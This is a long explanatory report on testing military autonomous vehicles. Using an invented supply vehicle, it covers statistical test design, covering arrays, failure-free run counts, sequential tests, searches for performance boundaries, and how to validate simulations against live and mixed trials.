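A computer could run 2,995 simulated encounters overnight, but each would depend on a model of how wet gravel looks to a camera. The Department of Defense classes fast simulation as a broad but simplified method, along with automated examination of source code and mathematical analysis of algorithms. Its accurate but small-scale methods include operational tests and mixed tests with real vehicles.

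The department advises alternating simulated and live tests, and starting small. The supply vehicle's team would begin by testing just the detector and its camera in 200,000 simulated encounters. Suppose the detector almost always succeeds in 180,000 of them and almost always fails in 5,000, mostly in thick fog. In the other 15,000, many with a low sun, it might succeed or fail. The team would use its live runs to test these uncertain conditions, because the department sees little value in tests with predictable results.

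If the live results match the simulated ones, the team adds more of the system or widens the conditions, then starts another cycle. It moves from the detector to all the software that interprets the surroundings, then to the whole vehicle, and finally to four vehicles with a supervisor. If the results don't match, the cause is usually a flaw in the models or assumptions behind the large batch of simulated tests, according to the department. The team then has to repair the models and rerun those tests before relying on them again.

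This approach can miss failures in conditions that the simulation wrongly rates as easy. If the simulated grass is too short, for example, a soldier lying in it will be easy to see, so his encounter will be among the 180,000 easy ones and no live run will include it. The team should therefore use some of its live runs, perhaps 10 out of 40, to test conditions that the simulation rates as easy. A detector that failed one time in five in those conditions would have only an 11% chance of passing all ten runs, so the team would probably catch a gross error, although ten clean runs wouldn't show that the detector is good.

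Two methods that share an assumption can also agree and both be wrong. If the team scores the detector on one collection of images and the simulated pedestrians come from the same collection, a gap in the collection will affect both results, and their agreement will look like confirmation. For each pair of methods, the team can ask what single mistake would spoil both results, then look for a method that the mistake wouldn't affect. Here, that might be a live test in which soldiers who know the route decide where to hide the dummies.

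### Order and stopping rules

Testers should search for hazards before any live driving, because the results determine which runs are safe to attempt. Broad, cheap tests should generally come before expensive ones, but operators need to take part from the start. Wallin concluded from the dogfighting trials that developers cannot wait until operational tests to talk to operators.

Within those limits, the team should first run the tests most likely to change the decision, in case later ones are cancelled. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. A team that has written down its reason for each test can argue better for keeping it.

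The team has to set its stopping rules before it sees the results. Suppose it claims that a supervisor watching four vehicles will take the right action within 15 seconds more than 90% of the time. It tests this by staging faults in a simulator, with a different supervisor each time. If 29 supervisors in a row respond correctly, the results support the claim at 95% confidence.

If one of the 29 gets it wrong, running 17 more trials gives the system a second chance to pass. A result of 45 correct responses out of 46 would have met the standard if the team had planned 46 trials from the start, but adding trials after a failure makes the test more lenient. If supervisors respond correctly only nine times out of ten, the chance of wrongly accepting the claim rises from 4.7% to 7.2%. The team can allow for extra trials if it plans them in advance and sets a stricter standard.

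Other rules can be simpler. Live driving stops if the vehicle does something not on the list of hazards, and resumes once the team has analysed it. The detector goes back to the developer if it misses people in conditions everyone considers easy. If the money runs out before a claim has enough evidence, the team reports it as unsupported or narrows it, for example to daylight. Testing can also end early when no plausible result would change the official's mind.

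The set below is one reasonable outcome for the supply vehicle.

| Claim (figures invented) | Challenge area | Methods | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moving vehicle comes within 2 metres of a person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters | Test coverage | Statistical test design, simulation, live runs with dummies | Live runs alone would take about 500 hours; a smaller number can check the simulation, including where it predicts no trouble |
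| The detector misses villagers no more often than soldiers | Data, ethics | AI model testing on an independent set of images | The developer's images may show few villagers; the 2024 manual requires an independent set |
| The vehicle never moves while a stop command is active | Safety | Formal verification of the stop logic, failure path testing | A low failure rate is not enough here; the proof covers the logic, and the tests cover faults in brakes and wiring |
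| Investigators can find the cause of 95% of unexpected stops | Black box components | Cognitive instrumentation | A sensible stop and a faulty one can look the same from outside; the contract has to guarantee access to the records |
| Supervisors take the right action within 15 seconds in more than nine cases out of ten | Human-autonomy teaming | Team performance measures in a simulator, then a field exercise | The simulator allows many staged faults without danger; the exercise adds fatigue and radio traffic |
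| The vehicle reaches a safe stopping place after it loses its data link | Integration, safety | System-theoretic process analysis, then mixed tests | The analysis can reveal places where an immediate stop is dangerous, such as a narrow bridge; the tests show what the vehicle does there |

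## Covering many operating conditions: designed experiments and searches for failures

The supply vehicle's team has to show that the vehicle comes within 2 metres of a person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, and the team's conclusions depend heavily on which encounters it stages. The team can use design of experiments, which spreads test runs across the operating conditions by statistical rules. It can also use a computer to search for conditions in which the vehicle fails.

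The Department of Defense says regulations require statistical test methods for American military systems. The STAT Center of Excellence publishes a planning guide for these methods, which reached version 12 in 2025. The department also warns against confusing test coverage with code coverage, the share of a program's source code that runs during a test. One drive on a sunny morning might run every line of the obstacle detector's code without showing the team how the detector performs in fog.

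### Factors, levels and responses

A factor is a condition that testers vary, and its levels are the settings they use. The response is what they measure. The supply vehicle's team might choose ten factors: light, rain, dust, road surface, vegetation, vehicle speed, and the person's posture, clothing, movement and distance from the track. Each has three levels, such as noon, low sun and night for light. (The vehicle's factors and figures are invented, as before.)

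The Department of Defense notes that coverage is harder to achieve when testers define their factors too broadly or too narrowly. A single "weather" factor would hide the difference between fog and rain, while separate factors for raindrop size and cloud height would probably waste test runs.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Suppose the detector misses 1% of people on dry gravel under a high sun, 2% if only the sun is low, 2% if only the gravel is wet, and 30% if the sun is low and the gravel is wet. A team that starts from the easiest condition and changes one factor at a time will see two small effects and never test a low sun and wet gravel together.

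Randomisation means running the tests in random order, so that influences nobody listed don't line up with a factor. If the team drove all its dry runs in the morning and its wet runs in the afternoon, dirt building up on the camera lens would look like an effect of rain. Full randomisation is often impossible outdoors because the team can't choose the weather for each run. The Department of Defense tells planners to allow for such limits. The team could group its runs by weather, randomise within each group, and return to each kind of weather on several days.

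Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect that exists. Suppose rain doubles the detector's miss rate from 10% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with the usual 5% risk of finding a change when there is none, the team needs about 200 runs in each condition. It needs far fewer if it records the distance at which the detector first registers the person. If rain shortens that distance by 8 metres on average, and the distance normally varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 metres, 26 runs in each condition are enough. A balanced design can use the same 52 runs to study several factors, because it splits all the runs in half for each factor, such as wet or dry and fast or slow.

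### Four ways to choose the conditions

The designs below differ enormously in cost, mainly because they make different assumptions about interactions.

| Design | Runs for ten factors at three levels | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full factorial | 59,049 | The effects of all factors and their interactions, at the chosen levels | Conditions between the levels, and factors nobody listed |
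| Fractional factorial | 27 in the smallest common version | The average effect of each factor, if interactions are small | Which of several overlapping effects produced a result |
| Space-filling | As many as the team can afford, often thousands in simulation | An approximate map of how the response changes across the whole range | Small pockets of failure between the points |
| Covering array for pairs | About 15 | Whether any two settings together always cause a failure | Larger combinations, occasional failures and failure rates |

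A **full factorial design** tests every combination of factor levels. With ten factors at three levels each, that means 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, which would take about 410 days of continuous testing at ten minutes a run. Such designs are practical for three or four factors, for example once earlier tests have shown which ones matter.

A **fractional factorial design** runs a carefully chosen part of the full set. The saving comes at the price of aliasing, which means that two different effects produce the same pattern in the results. The smallest example has three factors at two levels and runs four of the eight combinations:

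| Run | Sun | Gravel | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Dry | Fast |
| 2 | Low | Dry | Slow |
| 3 | High | Wet | Slow |
| 4 | Low | Wet | Fast |

Suppose the detector fails only when a low sun meets wet gravel, whatever the speed. It then fails only in run 4. Half of the fast runs and none of the slow ones have failed, so speed looks as important as sun or gravel. The team can test whether speed matters with a fifth run at low speed, on wet gravel with a low sun. Fractional designs work well for screening, as long as somebody checks surprising results before the developer starts a redesign.

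**Space-filling designs** suit simulations, where factors such as sun angle can take any value. Latin hypercube sampling, a common version, divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice once. Analysts then fit a surrogate model, a simple formula that approximates the simulation and predicts results between the simulated points. The Department of Defense suggests building separate surrogates for parts of a complex simulation and linking them. It also warns analysts to watch for overfitting, in which the formula matches the runs used to build it but predicts new ones badly.

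Test points become sparse quickly as factors are added. A failure that occurs only when each of ten factors is in a particular half of its range occupies 1/1,024 of the space. A thousand random points have about a 38% chance of missing it, and spreading them evenly along each factor does little to help. The Test Science Document Library lists a paper on how many runs such a study needs when each run yields only a success or a failure.

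### Fifteen runs for every pair

A **covering array** is a set of runs in which every combination of settings for any two factors appears at least once. The ten factors form 45 pairs with nine combinations each, or 405 in total. Each run covers 45 of them, so nine runs would be enough if no combination repeated. That is impossible with ten factors, but software can find a covering array with about 15 runs, which the team could drive in an afternoon.

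Covering arrays come from software testing, where many faults appear every time two particular settings coincide. If the vehicle's software always crashes at night in heavy rain, at least one of the 15 runs will reveal it. The runs may miss a fault that requires three settings, such as a failure to detect a person lying in tall grass under a low sun. The ten factors have 3,240 three-way combinations, and 15 runs can cover at most 1,800 of them, so at least 1,440 go untested.

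Most combinations also appear only once or twice. If the detector misses one person in five under a certain combination of light and surface, and the array includes that combination once, the team has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. When a run fails, the team must still find out which of its 45 pairs was responsible, if any. More runs can fix some of these problems, and some arrays cover every triple, but even those do not give a failure rate.

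### How many runs without a failure

For a failure rate, the team needs a different calculation. If the vehicle succeeds with probability R in each run, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability Rⁿ. The team wants a vehicle that falls short of the standard to have little chance of passing. If C is the confidence it wants, that chance should be no more than 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

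n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

which the team rounds up to a whole number. At 95% confidence, the formula gives the middle column below. The right-hand column shows the price of allowing one failure, which the team has to decide on in advance.

| Success rate to show | Runs with no failure | Runs with at most one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

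The number of runs in the middle column is roughly three divided by the permitted failure rate, so a permitted rate ten times lower requires about ten times as many runs.

The 95% means that a vehicle that falls short of the standard would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It is often misread as the probability that the vehicle meets the standard. Good vehicles can also fail the test. One with a true success rate of 99.9% has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs, even though its failure rate is a tenth of what the 99% standard permits. A team that expects to pass should either have a much better vehicle than the standard requires or plan a longer test that allows some failures.

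The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that the team samples them from the conditions in which the system will be used. Runs are not independent when they share something that affects the result. If the team drives 299 encounters over ten days, and whether the detector works depends largely on the light that day, the test has sampled only ten days' light. The evidence is then equivalent to somewhere between 10 and 299 independent runs, and the team can't use the formula to calculate the number.

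The second assumption fails whenever the team picks conditions for any reason other than how often they occur. Suppose the vehicle comes too close in 0.5 of every 1,000 encounters by day and in 20 of every 1,000 at night, and that a tenth of encounters on the route happen at night. Its overall rate on the route is 2.45 per 1,000, so it doesn't meet the claim. A team that tested only by day would see about 0.5 per 1,000 and would probably approve it. A team that split its runs equally between day and night would see about 10 per 1,000. It could correct this by weighting the day and night rates by their shares of real encounters, if it knew those shares.

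Designed experiments use an unrepresentative mix of conditions like this one to separate the effects of the factors. By the formula, 15 runs without a failure would support a success rate of only 82%. The 15 runs of a covering array don't support even that, because heavy rain is as common in the array as dry weather.

### Stopping early and using earlier results

In a sequential test, the team stops when the results so far meet a rule it set before the first run. Suppose a detector that misses 1% of dummies is acceptable and one that misses 5% is not, and the team wants at most a 5% risk of rejecting the first and at most a 5% risk of accepting the second. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 181, and the detector would pass with up to four misses.

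In the sequential version, the team keeps a running score. Each result adds to the score the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that result is with the bad detector than with the good one. A miss adds ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.61, and a detection subtracts 0.041. The team accepts the detector when the score falls to −2.94 and rejects it when the score rises to 2.94, which is ln(0.95/0.05). The team accepts a detector that starts with 72 detections in a row, and each miss adds 39 to the number of detections required. The team rejects a detector that misses twice in the first eight runs. On average, the test takes about 110 runs for the good detector and 65 for the bad one.

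Unlike the improvised extra trials with supervisors, this rule keeps the risk of error close to the planned level however often the team looks at the score. But it depends on the miss rate staying the same throughout, so if the developer updates the software after run 60, the team has to start again. The team also needs to mix the conditions from the beginning, because a test that starts with the dry runs may stop before it reaches the wet ones.

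The Department of Defense uses "sequential testing" more broadly, for tests in which earlier results guide later ones. It also recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier knowledge with new data. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) develops Bayesian approaches that draw on simulation and on contractor, developmental and operational tests, to help field weapons sooner. According to a presentation listed in the Test Science Document Library, planning tests this way can also use expert judgement, and often reduces the amount of testing required.

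The saving depends on how much weight the team gives the earlier results. Suppose the supply vehicle's team has 1,000 clean simulated encounters and wants to show a 99% success rate. If it counts each encounter as a tenth of a live run, it needs about 200 clean live runs instead of about 300. If it counts each as three-tenths, it needs no live runs. The mathematics does not determine the right weight, so the team should justify its choice using past comparisons between the simulation and live runs, and show the official how a lower weight would change the conclusion.

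### Searches for failures and performance boundaries

An automated search uses earlier results to choose new conditions to test. The Department of Defense describes searching for outliers and boundaries. Outliers are results far from the rest, which a program can flag by how many standard deviations they are from the average. Boundaries are places where the response changes quickly as the conditions change.

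Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool to help military test ranges find performance boundaries. Its first users included the Naval Undersea Warfare Center at Keyport. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) defines a performance boundary as a place where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in performance. For example, an undersea vehicle might complete its mission with an obstacle in one position but fail when the obstacle is slightly further west.

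The tool works in a loop:

1. Test engineers specify which conditions may vary and how to score each run.
2. The tool runs some scenarios in simulation and fits a surrogate model, which predicts the score elsewhere and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. It picks new scenarios where the predicted score changes steeply and the model is still uncertain.
4. It runs them, updates the model and repeats until it has used up its allowance of runs.
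5. It groups the results by outcome and pairs neighbouring scenarios that ended differently.

Both criteria in the third step are necessary because a search guided only by steepness would stay at the first boundary it found, while one guided only by uncertainty would eventually spread the runs evenly, much like a space-filling design.

The pairs are the useful output. For example, the supply vehicle's team might get two encounters that differ only in sun angle, where the detector finds the person at 12 degrees and misses them at 9. The team then has a candidate for a live test and a strong hint about the cause. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues later ranked scenarios by how well they help diagnose changes in behaviour (*Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles*, 2018).

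For their demonstration, Mullins and colleagues simulated an undersea vehicle that had to reach a goal about 2 kilometres away and return before its battery ran out. They varied the positions of three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, and scored whether the vehicle reached the goal and whether it got back. They gave the vehicle simple decision software so that there would be boundaries to find.

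Mullins and colleagues measured the search's performance on three mathematical functions whose boundaries they already knew. It found nearly all of the boundary in less than half the runs that Latin hypercube sampling needed. But these functions had only two or three inputs, and adding the third sharply increased the number of runs required. They acknowledge that the search doesn't avoid this increase, although it still does better than sampling evenly. The supply vehicle has ten factors, so its team can't assume the same reduction in runs.

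The tool's pairing step can also miss boundaries. In the three-input function, one of the two methods tested correctly labelled 60.5% of the scenarios near a boundary and missed the rest, though it never labelled a scenario as near a boundary when it wasn't. A team should therefore treat the output as an accurate but probably incomplete list of scenarios near boundaries.

### When the same scenario ends differently

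The original tool assumed that a scenario always ends the same way, but real vehicles have noisy sensors and drifting position estimates. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, generated 40,000 scenarios with five varying factors and ran each one ten times. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely on the first run, stayed safe but failed its mission on the second, and completed its mission but broke a safety rule on the third. Its route hardly changed between runs, but small errors in its position estimate carried it into a forbidden area or past its target.

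Mullins and colleagues then compared an improved search with an evenly spread Sobol design on artificial systems with adjustable noise. When noise was low, the search concentrated its runs more closely on the boundary between success and failure, but this advantage shrank as noise increased. At the highest noise levels, the search spread its runs like the Sobol design because success and failure overlapped almost everywhere, leaving no clear boundary to follow.

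Part of the remedy was to analyse distances, such as how close the vehicle came to its waypoint, instead of pass-or-fail scores. The boundaries in these measurements stayed stable even when drift made the vehicle consistently miss its target. This helped show that the navigation was unreliable but the decisions were consistent, a distinction that pass-or-fail scores had hidden. Engineers still had to choose the measurements, and including too many made the search less effective.

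For the supply vehicle, the team could record the distance at which the detector first registered the person and how much room the vehicle left. The team should also repeat each scenario near a boundary several times before concluding that the difference is real.

### Searches on other vehicles

Other searches change how the traffic around a vehicle behaves. Bak, Betz and colleagues (2021) tested autonomous racing software by changing what the other cars did in an otherwise fixed scenario. They varied this behaviour both at random and with a focused method that builds a branching tree of trials across a space defined by a few quantities of interest. They used the tests to evaluate overtaking and path planning.

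A search for collisions can produce scenarios in which no driver could avoid a crash, such as a pedestrian appearing one metre in front of a fast car. Rempe (2022), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, used a model of realistic traffic to generate crashes, then ran a second search for a way to avoid each one. Scenarios for which it found a way could help improve the driving software. The method produced realistic, challenging scenarios for both driving programs tested, and the crashes helped to tune one of them. The supply vehicle's team would benefit from the same filter, because a developer can reasonably dismiss a failure that no vehicle could have avoided.

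Some tools search for failures by varying the software's inputs instead of the vehicle's surroundings. *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre (NREC), describes the centre's toolkit, which feeds a system abnormal data, such as sensor readings outside the possible range, until the system behaves unsafely. This can expose programming errors that no realistic drive would trigger, but it reveals little about how the vehicle behaves when its sensors work.

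Searches usually need thousands of runs, so teams do them in simulation. The Department of Defense warns that the models must be sufficiently representative. Its 2025 guidebook lists three tools for these searches, with references from 2014, 2017 and 2020. A team that adopts one should first try it on a simplified version of its own system whose boundaries the team already knows.

### Why found failures do not give a failure rate

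A better search algorithm produces failures in a larger share of its runs, even when the vehicle stays the same. To estimate how often the vehicle would fail in use, the team also has to know how often each kind of situation occurs in use.

Suppose a search finds that the detector has trouble with people in pale clothing on dusty gravel under a low sun. The team then runs 1,000 more simulated encounters, half of them in those conditions and half drawn at random from everything else on the route. The vehicle comes too close in 100 of the 500 difficult encounters and in none of the others, so the raw failure rate is 10%. If the difficult conditions make up 1 in 10,000 real encounters, they contribute 0.0001 × 0.2, or 1 in 50,000, to the overall failure rate on the route.

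That looks far better than the required 1 in 1,000, but by the formula for clean runs, the other 500 runs only rule out a failure rate above about 6 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The vehicle may still miss the standard because of ordinary encounters that the team has barely tested, and more runs in the dust would not change this.

The weighting works here because the team set the shares before it ran the tests and knows how often the conditions occur. A boundary search picks its scenarios based on earlier results and may never visit some conditions, so the team usually can't do the same calculation with its runs. The team should keep a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate and withhold it from the developer. If the developer uses those encounters to fix the detector, the team will need a new sample to measure the repaired version.

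## Conditions that cannot be tested live often enough: simulation and mixed tests

Some encounters that matter most to the supply vehicle's safety, such as a child running onto wet gravel at dusk, are too rare or too dangerous to stage hundreds of times. The team can run them in simulation, but the results then depend on how well a computer model reproduces the gravel, the camera and the child. Mixed tests replace parts of the simulation with real equipment or people. (The vehicle's figures are again invented.)

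### From fast simulation to live trials

Moving down the table, the tests generally become more realistic and more expensive.

| Kind of test | What is real | What it adds | What it costs or leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster-than-real-time simulation | At most, the vehicle's software | Very large numbers of encounters | Simplifies sensors, ground and people |
| Processor-in-the-loop | The software and the vehicle's own computer | Whether decisions arrive in time | Runs only at normal speed |
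| Operators in simulators | The software, its computer and the supervisor | How people respond to the vehicle | Takes up operators' time and involves no real danger |
| Live, virtual and constructive testing | Usually the vehicle, with simulated traffic or threats | Real motion in situations too dangerous to stage | Needs complex links between real and simulated parts |
| Surrogate platform | The software, on a different vehicle | Real motion before the final vehicle is ready | Results may not carry over |
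| Live developmental and operational tests | Nearly everything | The most accurate results | Slow and expensive, so the team gets few runs |

The Department of Defense says fast simulation can examine trillions of scenarios. If an encounter lasts 20 seconds, 100 computers each running at 50 times normal speed can simulate 21.6 million encounters a day. At that rate, a trillion would take about 127 years. *A Systematic Digital Engineering Approach to Verification & Validation* (2025) describes a far smaller Army demonstration, which simulated a light tactical vehicle on a dirt road. Its 128 test cases combined different times of day, weather conditions and software versions.

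Detailed simulations can also be slow. Porter and colleagues heard from one high-priority programme that its most detailed simulations ran slower than real time. Some decision software works properly only at normal speed, so its simulations cannot be sped up, which removes the main advantage of simulation. One remedy is to run many simulations at once on a computing cluster, as in *Off-Road Autonomy Validation Using Scalable Digital Twin Simulations Within High-Performance Computing Clusters* (2024).

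Processor-in-the-loop testing reveals delays that fast simulation can hide. If the obstacle detector takes 0.05 seconds per image on a laboratory computer but 0.25 seconds on the vehicle's computer, the vehicle travels 2 metres further at top speed before it reacts. A simulation that pauses its world while the software computes would not show this delay. The team can then connect the same equipment to a simulated control post to see how a supervisor copes with delays and alarms.

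In live, virtual and constructive testing, "live" means real people and equipment in the field, "virtual" means real people operating simulated equipment, and "constructive" means simulated people operating simulated equipment. In a mixed test, the real supply vehicle could drive on an empty track while a computer adds a child to its camera images. A supervisor could watch the real vehicle and three simulated ones at the same time.

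What the test covers depends on where the simulated child enters the system. If the computer bypasses the camera and sends the software a message that there is a person 30 metres ahead, the test covers planning and braking but not detection. If the child is added to the images instead, a delay of 0.1 seconds puts the child a metre out of place at top speed.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared software-only simulation with tests of a real vehicle in simulated surroundings. In software-only simulation, the turning radius for left turns was 0.81 metres too small, an error of 45%, and the braking distance was 12% too short. With the real vehicle, the turning errors disappeared and the error in speed control fell from 28% to 15%. The software-only error for right turns was 0.16 metres, probably because engineers had calibrated the model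 on right turns. These figures wouldn't apply to a cargo vehicle, because the civilian vehicle was moving so slowly that it stopped within 0.18 metres. The supply vehicle's team should still check which manoeuvres its own model was calibrated on.

Even live tests use stand-ins. A pilot can pretend that a friendly fighter is hostile, but an autonomous aircraft may correctly recognise a friend and do nothing, and testers can't tell that from a malfunction. Porter and colleagues suggest changing the label inside the software, so that it treats the friendly aircraft as an enemy or a mannequin as a person. The supply vehicle team could then use a dummy to test how the vehicle responds to a person, but they would still need a separate test of whether the detector recognises people.

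### Testing the software on another vehicle

The Department of Defense describes testing aircraft software on a progression of surrogate aircraft, from a foam hobby aircraft to a small drone to the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that can carry experimental software. When testers understand the surrogate well, they can more easily tell whether a problem comes from the software or the aircraft.

DARPA's dogfighting software flew on the X-62A against simulated adversaries, with simulated weapons. The programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results" (DARPA, 2023). According to Edwards Air Force Base, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The team could correct faults quickly on this aircraft, but the early flights tested software that differed from the final version, so counting all 21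 flights as tests of that version would overstate how much it had been tested.

Other projects can reuse the same surrogate. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a week of X-62A flights with software designed to keep an aircraft within safe limits. The flights completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits.

A surrogate may also need its own simulation. Before missile-evasion flights, engineers adjusted an F-16 simulator to match the X-62A's altered aerodynamics and controls, according to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*. The supply vehicle's team could mount its software on an ordinary lorry with a safety driver. But if the lorry's camera is 2.5 metres high and the final vehicle's is 1.2 metres high, the lorry could detect a soldier lying in grass whom the final vehicle would miss.

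### Checking a simulation against live runs

Validation means checking whether a simulation is accurate enough for a particular use. *Co-Design of Rover Wheels and Control using Bayesian Optimization and Rover-Terrain Simulations* (2026) compared three wheel designs on loose sand. All three took longer in the physical test than in the simulation, which used a different towing force and approximate soil properties, but they finished in the predicted order. This result supports using the simulation to choose a wheel, but not to predict journey times. The evidence for the ranking is modest, because three designs would match the predicted order by chance one time in six.

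The team should set its tolerance before it sees the results, based on how large an error could change the decision. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) sets such limits for a civilian simulator, though it compares the simulator with simulated training exercises, not real flights. The limits for how far an aircraft could differ from its track in the exercises were 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles sideways, half the minimum separation between aircraft. Fewer than 8% of aircraft exceeded them, and the researchers checked those individually to make sure the error didn't create or remove a conflict with other traffic.

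For a matched comparison, the supply vehicle's team stages the same encounter live and in simulation, with the same speed, light, surface and software version. Suppose it does this 20 times, and the detector first registers the person at an average of 40 metres both live and in simulation. The vehicle needs 25 metres, because it travels 3 metres during the camera's delay and 20 while braking, which leaves a gap of 2.

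If the distances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 metres in simulation and 10 metres live, the detector registers the person too late about once in 3.5 million simulated encounters and once in 15 live ones. The Department of Defense therefore recommends comparing variability as well as averages. Twenty live runs are enough to show the difference, because the 95% confidence interval for the live standard deviation would run from about 7.6 to 14.6 metres, which excludes the simulated value of 3 metres.

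A simulation can also match the real system on one measurement and be badly wrong on another. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) used simulation to pick a safe test condition, then compared a real car's measurements under that condition with the simulated ones. Both cars rotated through the same angle, but the simulated car's rotation rate peaked at 208 degrees per second and the real car's at 40.

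### Two comparisons for military ground vehicles

*Developing Requirements to Validate Autonomous Ground Vehicle Simulations* (2022), by Thompson, Cox and colleagues at the US Military Academy, compares simulated and physical runs of Army autonomous vehicles. The runs used two navigation algorithms on two routes, and the measures were distance, average speed, moving time and the share of time spent moving. One algorithm had no data for the second route, which left at most 12 comparisons. The only difference significant at the 5% level was in one algorithm's average speed on the first route.

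Thompson and colleagues still concluded that the simulation wasn't a valid substitute for physical tests, because the samples were small and the data incomplete. Their caution was justified, since small samples often fail to reveal real differences. With three live and three simulated runs, for example, a two-sided exact test can't reach the 5% level even if every simulated vehicle is faster than every live one, because complete separation in one direction or the other happens by chance 10% of the time.

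The supply vehicle's team would do better to require that the confidence interval for the difference between the live and simulated average detection distances lie within its tolerance. If detection distances in live runs have a standard deviation of 10 metres, the team would need about 46 live runs to show that the averages agree to within 3 metres, even if the measured difference were zero and the simulated average were exact.

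Maps of the obstacles detected by the vehicle's laser scanner, or lidar, showed a difference between the simulated and physical runs that the summary measures had not. Maps from two physical runs both showed a building at the test site, but the map from the simulated course looked drastically different, and the researchers didn't know why. On the second route, two physical runs also differed from each other. When physical runs differ, testers need more of them to establish the normal range before they can judge whether a simulation falls within it.

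In *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Factors on Obstacle Detection and Avoidance*, Carruth, Goodin and colleagues divided their comparison into three phases. They tested three perception algorithms in simulation, then three path planners. In the third phase, they ran the software on a real MRZR-D4, a light off-road vehicle, and used the same scenarios and measures for real and simulated runs on hard and soft soil. The lidar was 1.8 metres above the ground in the first two phases and 0.75 metres in the third, on both the real and the simulated vehicle. The live runs therefore support the simulations with the lower lidar more directly than those with the higher one. They don't validate the simulated stereo camera, because the real vehicle never used one.

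### When live and simulated results disagree

When a live run and its simulated counterpart give different results, the usual cause is a flaw in the simulation, but the team should first check that the conditions of the two runs matched. A dirty lens or a software update between them could explain the difference. The team should also repeat the simulated run, because some simulators give different outcomes each time, as *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) points out.

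Suppose the detector registers a person at 40 metres in simulation and at 20 metres live. The team can play the recorded live images through the detector on the computer that ran the simulation. If the detector again registers the person at 20 metres, the simulated images are probably too easy. If it registers the person at 40 metres, the team should look for delays or other problems on the vehicle's computer.

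Vegetation is a likely source of error. Carruth and colleagues explain that simulators based on game engines don't model how a laser beam spreads, which has little effect on solid walls but can matter a great deal in plants. These simulators also can't accurately reproduce how tyres behave on soft soil. The team can test the simulated sensor separately. *Validating Sensor Models for Off-Road Autonomous Mobility* (Morales, Misko and colleagues, 2023) describes a validation framework and an experiment for a NATO project that did this.

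If the team adjusts the simulated grass until the simulation matches its 20 live runs, it needs other live runs to check the fix. It can set some aside at the start. If it can't fix the simulated grass, it can still use the simulation for bare gravel and test tall grass live.

### Fast stand-ins for slow simulations

A detailed simulation of the camera, the light and the grass might take 30 minutes per encounter, so 400 encounters would take more than eight days on one computer. A surrogate model, the kind of formula used in the search for performance boundaries, can predict the result of a new encounter almost instantly. (A surrogate model stands in for a simulation, while a surrogate platform stands in for a vehicle.)

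The team might fit the formula to 350 of the simulated encounters and use the other 50 to check its predictions. Suppose the predicted detection distance is 6 metres too long in all ten foggy encounters and 1.5 metres too short in the other 40. The average error is zero, even though the formula dangerously overestimates detection distance in fog. The Department of Defense recommends examining the individual errors for such biases. The team could then fit a separate formula for fog.

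A formula that closely fits the simulation's results still has the simulation's errors. If the simulated detection distance in fog is 5 metres too long and the formula adds another 6, the prediction is 11 metres too long. The formula is therefore most useful for choosing which encounters to simulate in detail or test live.

### How many live runs a simulated run is worth

*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) explains that results from contractor, developmental and operational testers are hard to combine because these testers have different aims and test at different levels of realism. The earlier approach of counting each simulated run as a fraction of a live run also works when some runs fail.

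Suppose the supply vehicle fails in 10 of 2,000 simulated encounters and 1 of 60 live ones, drawn from the same mix of conditions. The team starts with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the tests. This has the same effect as adding one failure and one success to the results. If w is the weight of a simulated run, the estimated failure rate is

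(1 + 1 + 10w) / (2 + 60 + 2,000w).

The final column gives the rate that the true failure rate has a 95% probability of being below, if the weight is right.

| Weight of a simulated run | Live runs the simulation counts as | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.6% | 0.9% |

The choice of weight changes the estimate more than fivefold. Even at 0.05, the simulation counts for more than the live tests. None of these weights supports the claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 encounters. A looser limit of 2% would be met at a weight of 1 but missed at 0.05.

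The 60 live runs can't determine how much weight to give the simulated runs. If the simulated failure rate of 0.5% were correct, the team would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one failure in the live runs. If the true rate were 3%, it would have a 46% chance of seeing no more than one. A single failure is therefore compatible with both rates. Five live failures would clearly conflict with the simulated rate, and the team should then stop counting the simulated runs until it has found the cause.

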